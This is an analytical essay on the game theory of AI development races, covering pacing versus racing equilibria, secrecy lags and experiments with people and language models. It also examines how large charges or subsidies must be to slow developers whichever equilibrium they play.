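Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below this cutoff, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm can get at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does.

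The other cutoff is the hazard above which a firm would slow down even if its rival always races. If the firm slows from 1 to g at the threshold, it avoids the hazard λ for a while but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. Its rival goes at full speed either way, so β does not matter. It is therefore an equilibrium for both firms to race when λ is at most (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, and at the cutoffs themselves, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range of hazards at which the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

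With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table also uses a discount rate of 3, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

| Effective hazard | Payoff from pacing | Payoff from racing | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.323 | Pacing |

Raising the effective hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes racing worse for both firms but removes neither equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the hazard is 0.9, a firm with a small lead can either keep racing or move at the speed of safety until its rival draws level. If the rival will keep racing anyway, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down. The leader therefore keeps racing, although it earns only 1.5 per cent more by doing so.

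Milgrom and Roberts's theorem on policy, as applied to the speed game, does not cover this game, because a strategy here is a plan for every possible situation rather than a single speed. Fudenberg and Koh prove a comparable result about which equilibria exist. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard or greater patience never shrinks the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium, and never enlarges the range in which racing is one. As with the static theorem, the effect may be zero.

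Safety progress favours pacing here, whereas in the speed-and-safety game it made developers faster. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets a firm that moves with the threshold grow faster, which reduces the advantage of racing. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at every distance above the threshold. If the rate of safety progress, g, rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff falls from 1.0 to 0.8, which is below the hazard, so racing stops being an equilibrium. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows with distance, faster safety progress lowers the effective hazard as well as the cutoff, and racing can remain an equilibrium.

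Even in a pacing equilibrium, firms that are already far above the threshold keep racing, because waiting for safety would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. A policy might therefore work if it came early but fail if it came later, even if the rules governing the hazard and profits stayed the same.

### Pacing when progress is hidden

In the setup so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed delay before new AI models are deployed. The models stay hidden during the delay, and they affect profit and danger only once deployed. A firm can then race secretly and build a lead before its rival notices. If both firms threaten to race forever once they detect a departure from pacing, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.

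Between the cutoffs, a higher hazard leaves the list of equilibria unchanged when progress is visible, but it makes pacing much more robust to secrecy. Their formula for a constant hazard measures this effect. With the numbers in the table, pacing remains an equilibrium with a lag of up to 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, and up to 0.61, about seven times as long, when it is 0.9. A unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, so these lags do not translate into months.

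Reducing the lag directly would also help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from having outside evaluators track their internal progress, which is also the first step in Amodei's proposal for pacing the frontier. Evaluators could make a promise to go slowly believable, but a firm that expected its rival to race would still race, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

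The model probably understates the firms' reasons to slow down, because a disaster hurts them only through lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted some of the harm to society. On the other hand, the model has only two firms, and safety advances at a rate they can't affect. Real developers do much of the safety research themselves, so a pause that also interrupted that research would gain less than a pause does in the model.

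### Behaviour when costs change but equilibria do not

The clearest evidence that incentives affect which equilibrium people play comes from a simpler game. In *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) put people in pairs and asked each to choose an effort between 110 and 170. Each person earned the smaller of the two efforts, minus a cost per unit of their own effort, which was 0.25 in one treatment and 0.75 in another. At either cost, the best reply is to match the other person's effort, so every common effort from 110 to 170 is an equilibrium.

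The change in the cost of effort does not affect the highest or lowest equilibrium, or the best reply to a known effort. Yet behaviour changed a great deal, with people choosing high efforts when the cost was low and low efforts when it was high. They were randomly matched with new partners, so the difference did not come from pairs who had learned to trust each other.

Doubt about what the other person will do explains why people choose less effort when it costs more. Suppose two people are choosing the same effort and one considers adding a unit. At a cost of 0.25 per unit, that person gains 0.75 if the partner also goes higher and loses 0.25 if not, so the extra effort is worthwhile at even odds. At a cost of 0.75, the possible gain is only 0.25 and the possible loss is 0.75, so it isn't. Goeree and Holt predicted the change using a generalisation of risk dominance that also allows for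 random mistakes. If AI developers were as unsure of one another as these participants were, a policy could similarly slow a race without changing any of its equilibria.

Supermodularity can also affect whether people reach an equilibrium at all. Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, ran experiments with a game designed to make people take account of the costs they impose on others. They varied one parameter so that some versions were supermodular, some fell just short of the threshold for supermodularity and some fell far short. Play converged significantly better in the supermodular and nearly supermodular versions than in those far below the threshold. Crossing the threshold made no significant difference by itself, and neither did going far beyond it.

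A race model that narrowly fails the cross-derivative test may therefore still describe developers who reach an equilibrium. But Chen and Gazzale's game has only one equilibrium, so their experiment gives evidence about whether players reach equilibrium but not about which one they would choose if there were several.

### People and language models in the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment comes closer to an AI race. Between June 2024 and July 2025, they recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the task. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing one race against another person. After every round, they saw both players' choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. They were paid £2 plus a bonus, with 100 points worth £2.

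The main analysis included 97 people who faced a maximum setback risk of 0.1, 105 who faced 0.6 and 136 who faced 0.9. If participants had committed to always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe, Unsafe would have been the only equilibrium at 0.1, and both would have been equilibria at 0.6 and 0.9. Risk dominance would then predict a switch from Unsafe to Safe between 0.6 and 0.9.

No such switch occurred. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time at a risk of 0.1, 55.8 per cent at 0.6 and 56.4 per cent at 0.9. The planned comparison, between 0.6 and 0.9, found no significant difference. In direct comparisons, the share at 0.1 was higher than at the other levels, but the difference was barely significant, and it was not significant in regressions that controlled for participants' characteristics.

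Even this small difference is hard to interpret, because Fernández Domingos and Han ran the three treatments at different times and with different mixes of people. They added the 0.1 treatment after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants at 0.1, 23 per cent at 0.6 and 43 per cent at 0.9.

Participants could also change their action during the race. When strategies that copy the rival's last move are included, Fernández Domingos and Han find that the only equilibrium at 0.9 is to start Safe and copy, so two such players stay Safe throughout. At 0.1 and 0.6, equilibrium players start and stay Unsafe. This version predicts an even sharper fall in Unsafe play between 0.6 and 0.9. Their evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, comes close to the observed shares only if players respond weakly to differences in payoff and often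 experiment.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The table shows how often five of these models chose Unsafe, alongside the human results. Each model had 20 players at each level of risk.

| Share of Unsafe choices (per cent) | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
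|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but still chose it more than half the time at a risk of 0.9, where Safe is risk-dominant. The two GPT models hardly responded to risk. GPT-5-nano mostly chose Safe even at 0.1, where Unsafe is the better action whatever the rival does. Over the first five rounds, the other two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe 22 and 33 per cent of the time respectively, compared with 56 per cent for people. Opus 5 came closest to switching completely, choosing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.

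GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 per cent over the first five rounds is close to the human figure, but Pham and colleagues found that people produced a wider variety of action sequences than any single model. They grouped the sequences into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 per cent. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each action, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent. A model that cannot calculate the payoffs may choose Safe because of its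 label rather than the incentives.

In a separate test, Pham and colleagues told models how willing the company's executive was to take risks. These instructions had a much larger effect than most changes in setback risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the five models in the table, the largest change from raising the setback risk from 0.1 to 0.9 was 46 points. The researchers describe their findings as exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested, so the results are weak evidence about how companies would respond to policy.

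People responded more to a rival's conduct than to the size of the risk. In one of Fernández Domingos and Han's regressions, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, a much larger difference than any between risk levels. Participants who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. We cannot tell from the regressions whether early moves push a pair towards one outcome, because each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. If they do, a policy that made developers' first responses more cautious could have a lasting effect, even if it changed their payoffs only slightly.

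## How large a policy must be to work whichever equilibrium is played

A government that cannot predict which equilibrium developers will play can make a policy large enough to work whichever one they play. A policy is large enough if the fastest equilibrium after it is no faster than the slowest equilibrium before it. Developers then cannot end up going faster than they did without the policy, even if they switch equilibria. The same holds if developers are not in equilibrium but choose rationalizable speeds.

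In the speed game, a charge of 0.02 is too small to guarantee a lower speed, because the fastest equilibrium with the charge is 0.785 and the slowest without it is 0.146. A charge of 0.03 is large enough, because it leaves only one equilibrium, near 0.087. The threshold is about 0.0272, where the fast equilibrium disappears.

An analyst can run the test without finding any equilibrium, by computing two sequences of best replies. The first starts at full speed with the charge and falls, and the second starts at zero without the charge and rises. The policy passes as soon as a speed in the first sequence is no higher than one in the second. With a charge of 0.03, this takes about 60 rounds.

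The test is strict enough to reject the charge of 0.02, even though developers who kept replying to one another's last speeds would slow down under it. Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026), in *Changing the Game*, go to the other extreme and assume that players keep playing the old equilibrium for as long as it remains one. A tax or subsidy then has no effect unless it destroys that equilibrium, so they favour removing or replacing the actions that support it.

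A speed limit removes actions in this way, and its effect in the speed game depends on whether it is above or below 0.5. With a limit of 0.6, both developers can stay at 0.6, because each would like to go faster than a rival at that speed. With a limit of 0.49, the best reply to a rival at the limit is 0.488, and the developers gradually slow each other down to 0.146. Of these two limits, only 0.49 passes the test. A limit of 0.146 would pass whatever the payoffs were, provided the government could enforce it on everyone.

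### Charges that end

A charge large enough to pass the test need not be permanent. Suppose developers have slowed to 0.087 under a charge of 0.03 and the government then removes the charge. Their best replies then rise to 0.117, 0.130 and 0.137, and they settle at 0.146. The equilibrium at 0.854 exists again, but they do not return to it, because neither wants to race against a slow rival. Developers racing at 0.854 slow only to 0.785 under a temporary charge of 0.02, and they return to 0.854 when it ends.

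The charge has to last until both developers' speeds fall below 0.5, the dividing line without a charge. If both start at 0.854 and each responds to the other's last speed, a charge of 0.03 takes 50 rounds to do this. If the government ends the charge after 49 rounds, their speeds are still 0.511 and rise again. A charge of 0.06 takes only 9 rounds, and each developer pays about a third as much in total. A government that expects to lose political support for the policy would therefore do better with a high charge for a short time.

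*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006) found this kind of persistence in the laboratory. Participants earned more if they coordinated on high effort, but the benefit was small at first and groups typically settled on an inefficient outcome. Raising the benefit improved coordination, and lowering it again had little effect once a group had reached higher effort. Large increases in the benefit worked no better than small ones, which does not fit the sharp threshold in the speed game. The game was also fixed, whereas the rewards in an AI race can change after a charge has ended.

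A larger prize could restart the race. If the base return to speed rises from 0.10 to above about 0.127, the slow equilibrium disappears, and at 0.13 the only equilibrium is 0.913. If the government had kept the charge of 0.03, the slow equilibrium would not disappear until the base return exceeded 0.157. A permanent charge thus protects against later changes in the market, even when developers no longer need it to stay slow.

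A new entrant could also undo a policy that had worked for years. Suppose each developer responds to the average speed of its rivals, two developers are at 0.146, and a third enters at 0.854. If the entrant responds to the others immediately, it finds that speed earns little, and all three end up at 0.146. But if it stays at 0.854 for one more round, the others speed up to 0.5 and then to 0.70. By the time the entrant responds, they are fast enough to make racing worthwhile, and all three end up at 0.854. An entrant might stay fast that long because it has patient investors or misjudges the market.

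### The cost of a guarantee

In the Safe/Unsafe game, guaranteeing that developers choose Safe takes a much larger charge on Unsafe than making Safe risk-dominant. At a maximum risk of 0.6, Unsafe is worth 21.8 points more than Safe against an Unsafe rival and 10.36 points less against a Safe one. Safe becomes risk-dominant once the charge exceeds 5.72, the average of 21.8 and −10.36. But the Unsafe equilibrium remains unless the charge exceeds 21.8, so a charge just above 5.72 fails the selection-free test.

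A charge just above 21.8 on one developer alone is enough to work whichever equilibrium is played. That developer then prefers Safe whatever its rival does. The rival can work this out, and it prefers Safe against a Safe developer even without a charge, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose Safe.

Neither policy collects any money if it works, because nobody chooses Unsafe. A subsidy of the same size for choosing Safe has the same effect on incentives, but the government has to pay it every time. Each amount in the table makes a developer indifferent, so the actual policy must be slightly larger.

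| Policy at p = 0.6 | Is Unsafe by both still an equilibrium? | Charges collected if both are Safe | Cost of equivalent subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.72 for each developer | Yes, but Safe is risk-dominant | 0 | 11.44 |
| 21.8 for one developer | No | 0 | 21.8 |
| 21.8 for each developer | No | 0 | 43.6 |

Even if no developer ends up paying the charge, it deters them only if they believe the government would collect it. A developer near bankruptcy may be unable to pay 21.8 points, and one that expects an exemption may ignore the threat.

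A government can also make a subsidy nearly free by attaching a condition to it. It could promise one developer slightly more than 21.8 points if that developer chooses Safe and its rival chooses Unsafe. This insures the developer against losing the race by being careful, so Safe becomes its best choice whatever the rival does. The rival then chooses Safe too, and the government pays nothing. As with the charge, this works only if the rival prefers Safe when the insured developer chooses Safe.

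In the speed game, developers never stop completely, so a charge on speed always costs them something. At the equilibrium speed of 0.087, a charge of 0.03 per unit of speed costs each developer about 0.0026. A government could create the same incentive by paying developers 0.03 for each unit by which their speed fell below 1, but this would cost about 0.027 per developer, about ten times what the charge would raise.

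### Why the cheapest guarantee is unequal

The same problem arises in contracting when someone wants a group of people to join a project and each is keener to join if the others do. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what happens when the person offering the contracts cannot choose which equilibrium the others play, or has to offer everyone the same terms. The cheapest way to guarantee participation is often to divide and conquer, by paying some people enough to join alone and relying on the rest to follow.

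Vives and Vravosinos explain the method for a team in which each member decides whether to make an effort. The designer ranks the members and pays each one just enough to make effort worthwhile if everyone earlier in the ranking makes an effort and nobody later does. A tiny extra payment breaks ties. Effort is then the best choice for the first member whatever the others do, for the second given that the first does, and so on. If the designer only needed effort by all to be one of several equilibria, it could pay each member just enough to make an effort when all the others do. The difference between the two totals is the extra amount needed to rule out the other equilibria. At a risk of 0.6 in the Safe/Unsafe game, Safe development by both is already an equilibrium with no subsidy, so the full 21.8 points goes toward making it the only one.

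The saving from unequal payments grows with the number of developers. Suppose there were three, and the advantage of Unsafe fell in equal steps from 21.8 to 5.72 to −10.36 as the number of Safe rivals rose from zero to two. The ranked subsidies would be 21.8, 5.72 and 0, for a total of about 27.5. An equal subsidy would have to be 21.8 each, for a total of 65.4, because at least one developer must be willing to choose Safe while both rivals are Unsafe.

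Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003) showed that the best scheme may reward people differently even if they are identical and all do the same thing. Negligible differences can also lead to large differences in reward. This would cause trouble in an industry with good lobbyists, since a company could gain a lot by appearing slightly different from its competitors.

The choice between a charge and a subsidy affects fairness as well as cost. A charge that applies to only one developer can still leave both with equal payoffs. In the Safe/Unsafe game, both earn 59 points under the charge. With a subsidy of 21.8, the favoured developer would earn 80.8 and its rival 59.

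People may also accept unequal pay more readily than expected. *Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay* tested Winter's game in the laboratory and found that unequal pay did not reduce effort. As participants gained experience, unequal pay helped them coordinate, which made them more efficient. Participants made less effort when a person, rather than a random process, had given them low pay, whether or not the pay was unequal. Executives who answer to shareholders may react differently, and could challenge an unequal charge in court.

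The rival must also know about the charge or subsidy. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone sees them, but not when offers are private and a person who receives an unexpected offer keeps the same beliefs about what the others received. A confidential agreement between a government and one AI company would therefore do little to reassure that company's competitors.

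### Cheaper policies that rely on beliefs

If developers follow risk dominance, the government can spend less and divide the money in many ways. At a risk of 0.6, a developer in the Safe/Unsafe game prefers Safe only if it thinks its rival will choose Safe with probability above about 0.68. In *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) express risk dominance as the condition that two players' required probabilities add up to no more than 1. Here they add up to about 1.36. A total subsidy of 11.44 reduces the sum to 1, whether the government pays 5.72 to each developer or the full amount to one.

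A divide-and-conquer scheme can guarantee that both developers choose Safe for the same cost as making Safe risk dominant. As Sákovics and Steiner explain, the cheapest version also taxes the later players until they are barely willing to take part. A government could pay one developer 21.8 for choosing Safe and charge the other 10.36 for the same choice, at a net cost of 11.44. However, few governments would want to defend a tax on safe development.

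Heijmans and Suetens, in *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, compared the two approaches in experiments where the cheapest policy of each type cost the same. Subsidies that made the better equilibrium risk-dominant increased coordination more effectively, or at lower cost, than divide-and-conquer subsidies. This is a problem for the selection-free test, because a policy that guarantees the outcome in theory did worse in the experiments than one that does not. Divide and conquer may have done worse because the unsubsidised player has to trust the other's reasoning, while equal subsidies give both players a direct incentive.

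When players differ, the subsidy needed depends on who receives it. In Sákovics and Steiner's two-player example, a project succeeds only if both invest. Suppose investing costs each player 6, and success is worth 8 to one and 12 to the other. A guarantee costs 6, enough to make one player invest whatever the other does. Making investment risk-dominant takes a subsidy of 2 if it goes to the player with less to gain, or 3 if it goes to the other. The player with more to gain responds strongly to its partner's chances of investing, so the planner can motivate it by subsidizing the partner.

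When there are many players, Sákovics and Steiner recommend subsidising those whose actions affect others most and who are least sensitive to what others do. Their example is department stores in shopping malls, which receive large rent discounts because they attract customers for the smaller shops but depend little on those shops. The equivalent in an AI race would be a developer whose pace all its competitors watch but which largely ignores theirs. The market leader might fit the first part of this description, but not the second if it fears losing its position.

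Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* determines whom to approach first in games where a single function, scaled by a weight for each player, tracks every player's incentives. The best scheme starts with the players with the lowest weights, and it remains the best under every equilibrium selection rule more pessimistic than choosing the equilibrium that maximises this function. A government could therefore use the same ranking without deciding exactly how pessimistic to be.

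Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, chooses whom to treat in a network by judging each plan by its worst equilibrium, which requires no assumption about which equilibrium people play. The method adds one person at a time, choosing whoever raises welfare most. Wang applied it to microfinance data from 43 Indian villages, 16 of which showed strategic complementarity. In all 16, welfare was higher in the worst equilibrium under Wang's plan than in the best equilibrium under the plan a charity had used, so Wang's plan passes the selection-free test with the charity's plan as the starting point. The welfare figures come from an estimated model, not from a trial of the new plan, and no comparable data exist for AI developers.

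### Unknown payoffs

These calculations assume that the government knows the payoffs. Suppose it believes that the maximum risk p is 0.6 and charges one developer 22 points for choosing Unsafe. If p is really 0.55, Unsafe is worth 25.2 points more than Safe against an Unsafe rival, which exceeds the charge, so both developers can continue to race. If p is 0.5, a charge of 29 makes the first developer choose Safe, but its rival still gains 1.8 points by choosing Unsafe, so the government has to charge both.

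*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) warns that setting a charge much too high can cause a coordination failure of its own when the planner does not know which outcome is best. A very high charge can look attractive because nobody pays a charge that succeeds. Suppose the government charges one developer 60 points and p turns out to be only 0.1. The charged developer chooses Safe and its rival chooses Unsafe. Together they earn about 115 points, compared with 118 if both were Safe and 122 if both were Unsafe. The Safe developer loses almost all its earnings, though the public might still prefer this outcome to a race in which both are Unsafe.

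Heijmans instead uses a global game to find subsidies that make each player willing to take part when it is unsure whether the others will. These subsidies are equal for identical players and do not make taking part the best choice regardless of what others do. With two players, each subsidy equals the cost of taking part minus half the benefit of success. The same reasoning gives a subsidy of 5.72 points for each developer in the Safe/Unsafe game.

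*Equity and Efficiency* (Heijmans 2024) also addresses the objection to unequal treatment. It shows that as uncertainty about the payoffs vanishes, the cost of an equal subsidy approaches that of the best unequal one. Equal treatment therefore need not be expensive, but this result depends on how players reason about one another's private signals, and the selection-free test avoids assumptions of that kind.

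### Developers outside the jurisdiction

A government that can charge only one of the two developers in the speed game has to charge it about twice as much to eliminate the fast equilibrium, which disappears when the charge exceeds about 0.054, compared with 0.027 if both pay. At 0.055, the charged developer slows to 0.073 and its foreign rival to 0.112. Both speeds are below 0.146, so the policy passes the test. Each developer's payoff is −0.66 in the fast equilibrium, and it rises to −0.13 for the charged developer and −0.08 for the foreign one. That difference would give the charged company a reason to move abroad.

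The policy works only if the rival slows down in response. In the Safe/Unsafe game, a foreign developer that estimated the maximum risk at 0.4 would race anyway, and the policy would let it win the prize.

With many players, a policy that reaches too few can split the group. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies a planner who changes how a share of the players respond to risk. Under some conditions, treating a small share changes nothing, treating a larger share leaves the treated players on the efficient action and the others on the inefficient one, and only a still larger share brings everyone to the efficient action. The split can leave the players worse off overall than if all had stayed on the inefficient action. A coalition of a few cautious countries could face the same problem if it grew large enough to cause a split but not large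 enough to bring in everyone else.

### Misjudging how strongly speeds reinforce each other

The size of the charge needed also depends on how much a rival's speed adds to the return, which the speed game sets at up to 0.8. Suppose the true figure is 0.9 and the base return is 0.05 instead of 0.10, so that the middle equilibrium stays at 0.5. The slowest and fastest equilibria are then 0.059 and 0.941. A charge of 0.03, which was large enough before, lowers the fastest equilibrium only to 0.889. The government would need a charge above 0.059, so an error of one eighth in this coefficient more than doubles the charge required.

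To calculate the required charge for other values, let k be the coefficient and set the base return at (1 − k)/2. If y is the distance of the common speed from 0.5, the best reply without a charge exceeds that speed by

(1.5k − 1)y − 2ky³.

The fast equilibrium disappears once the charge is larger than the highest value of this expression for positive y, which is

(2/3)(1.5k − 1)√((1.5k − 1)/(6k)).

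| Coefficient k | Slowest speed | Fastest speed | Slope of best reply at either | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.689 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.211 | 0.789 | 0.75 | 0.014 |
| 0.80 | 0.146 | 0.854 | 0.60 | 0.027 |
| 0.85 | 0.098 | 0.902 | 0.45 | 0.043 |
| 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.30 | 0.059 |

The smaller the slope in the table, meaning the less developers react to each other, the larger the charge has to be. When k is 0.9, developers in the fast equilibrium barely react to small changes in each other's speed, because both are close to the flat top of the S-shaped curve. An analyst who measured their reactions during a race might wrongly conclude that complementarity was weak and a small charge would be enough. The analyst would learn little from these small adjustments about how developers would behave at the moderate speeds they would have to pass through to slow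 down.

A government unsure whether k is 0.8 or 0.9 could charge 0.06, which is enough in both cases. If k is 0.8, developers slow to 0.045, about half the speed that a charge of 0.03 would have produced. If k is 0.9, they stop. If either result is slower than the government wants, it could lower the charge once developers had slowed, and they would settle in the slow equilibrium for the lower charge instead of returning to the fast one.
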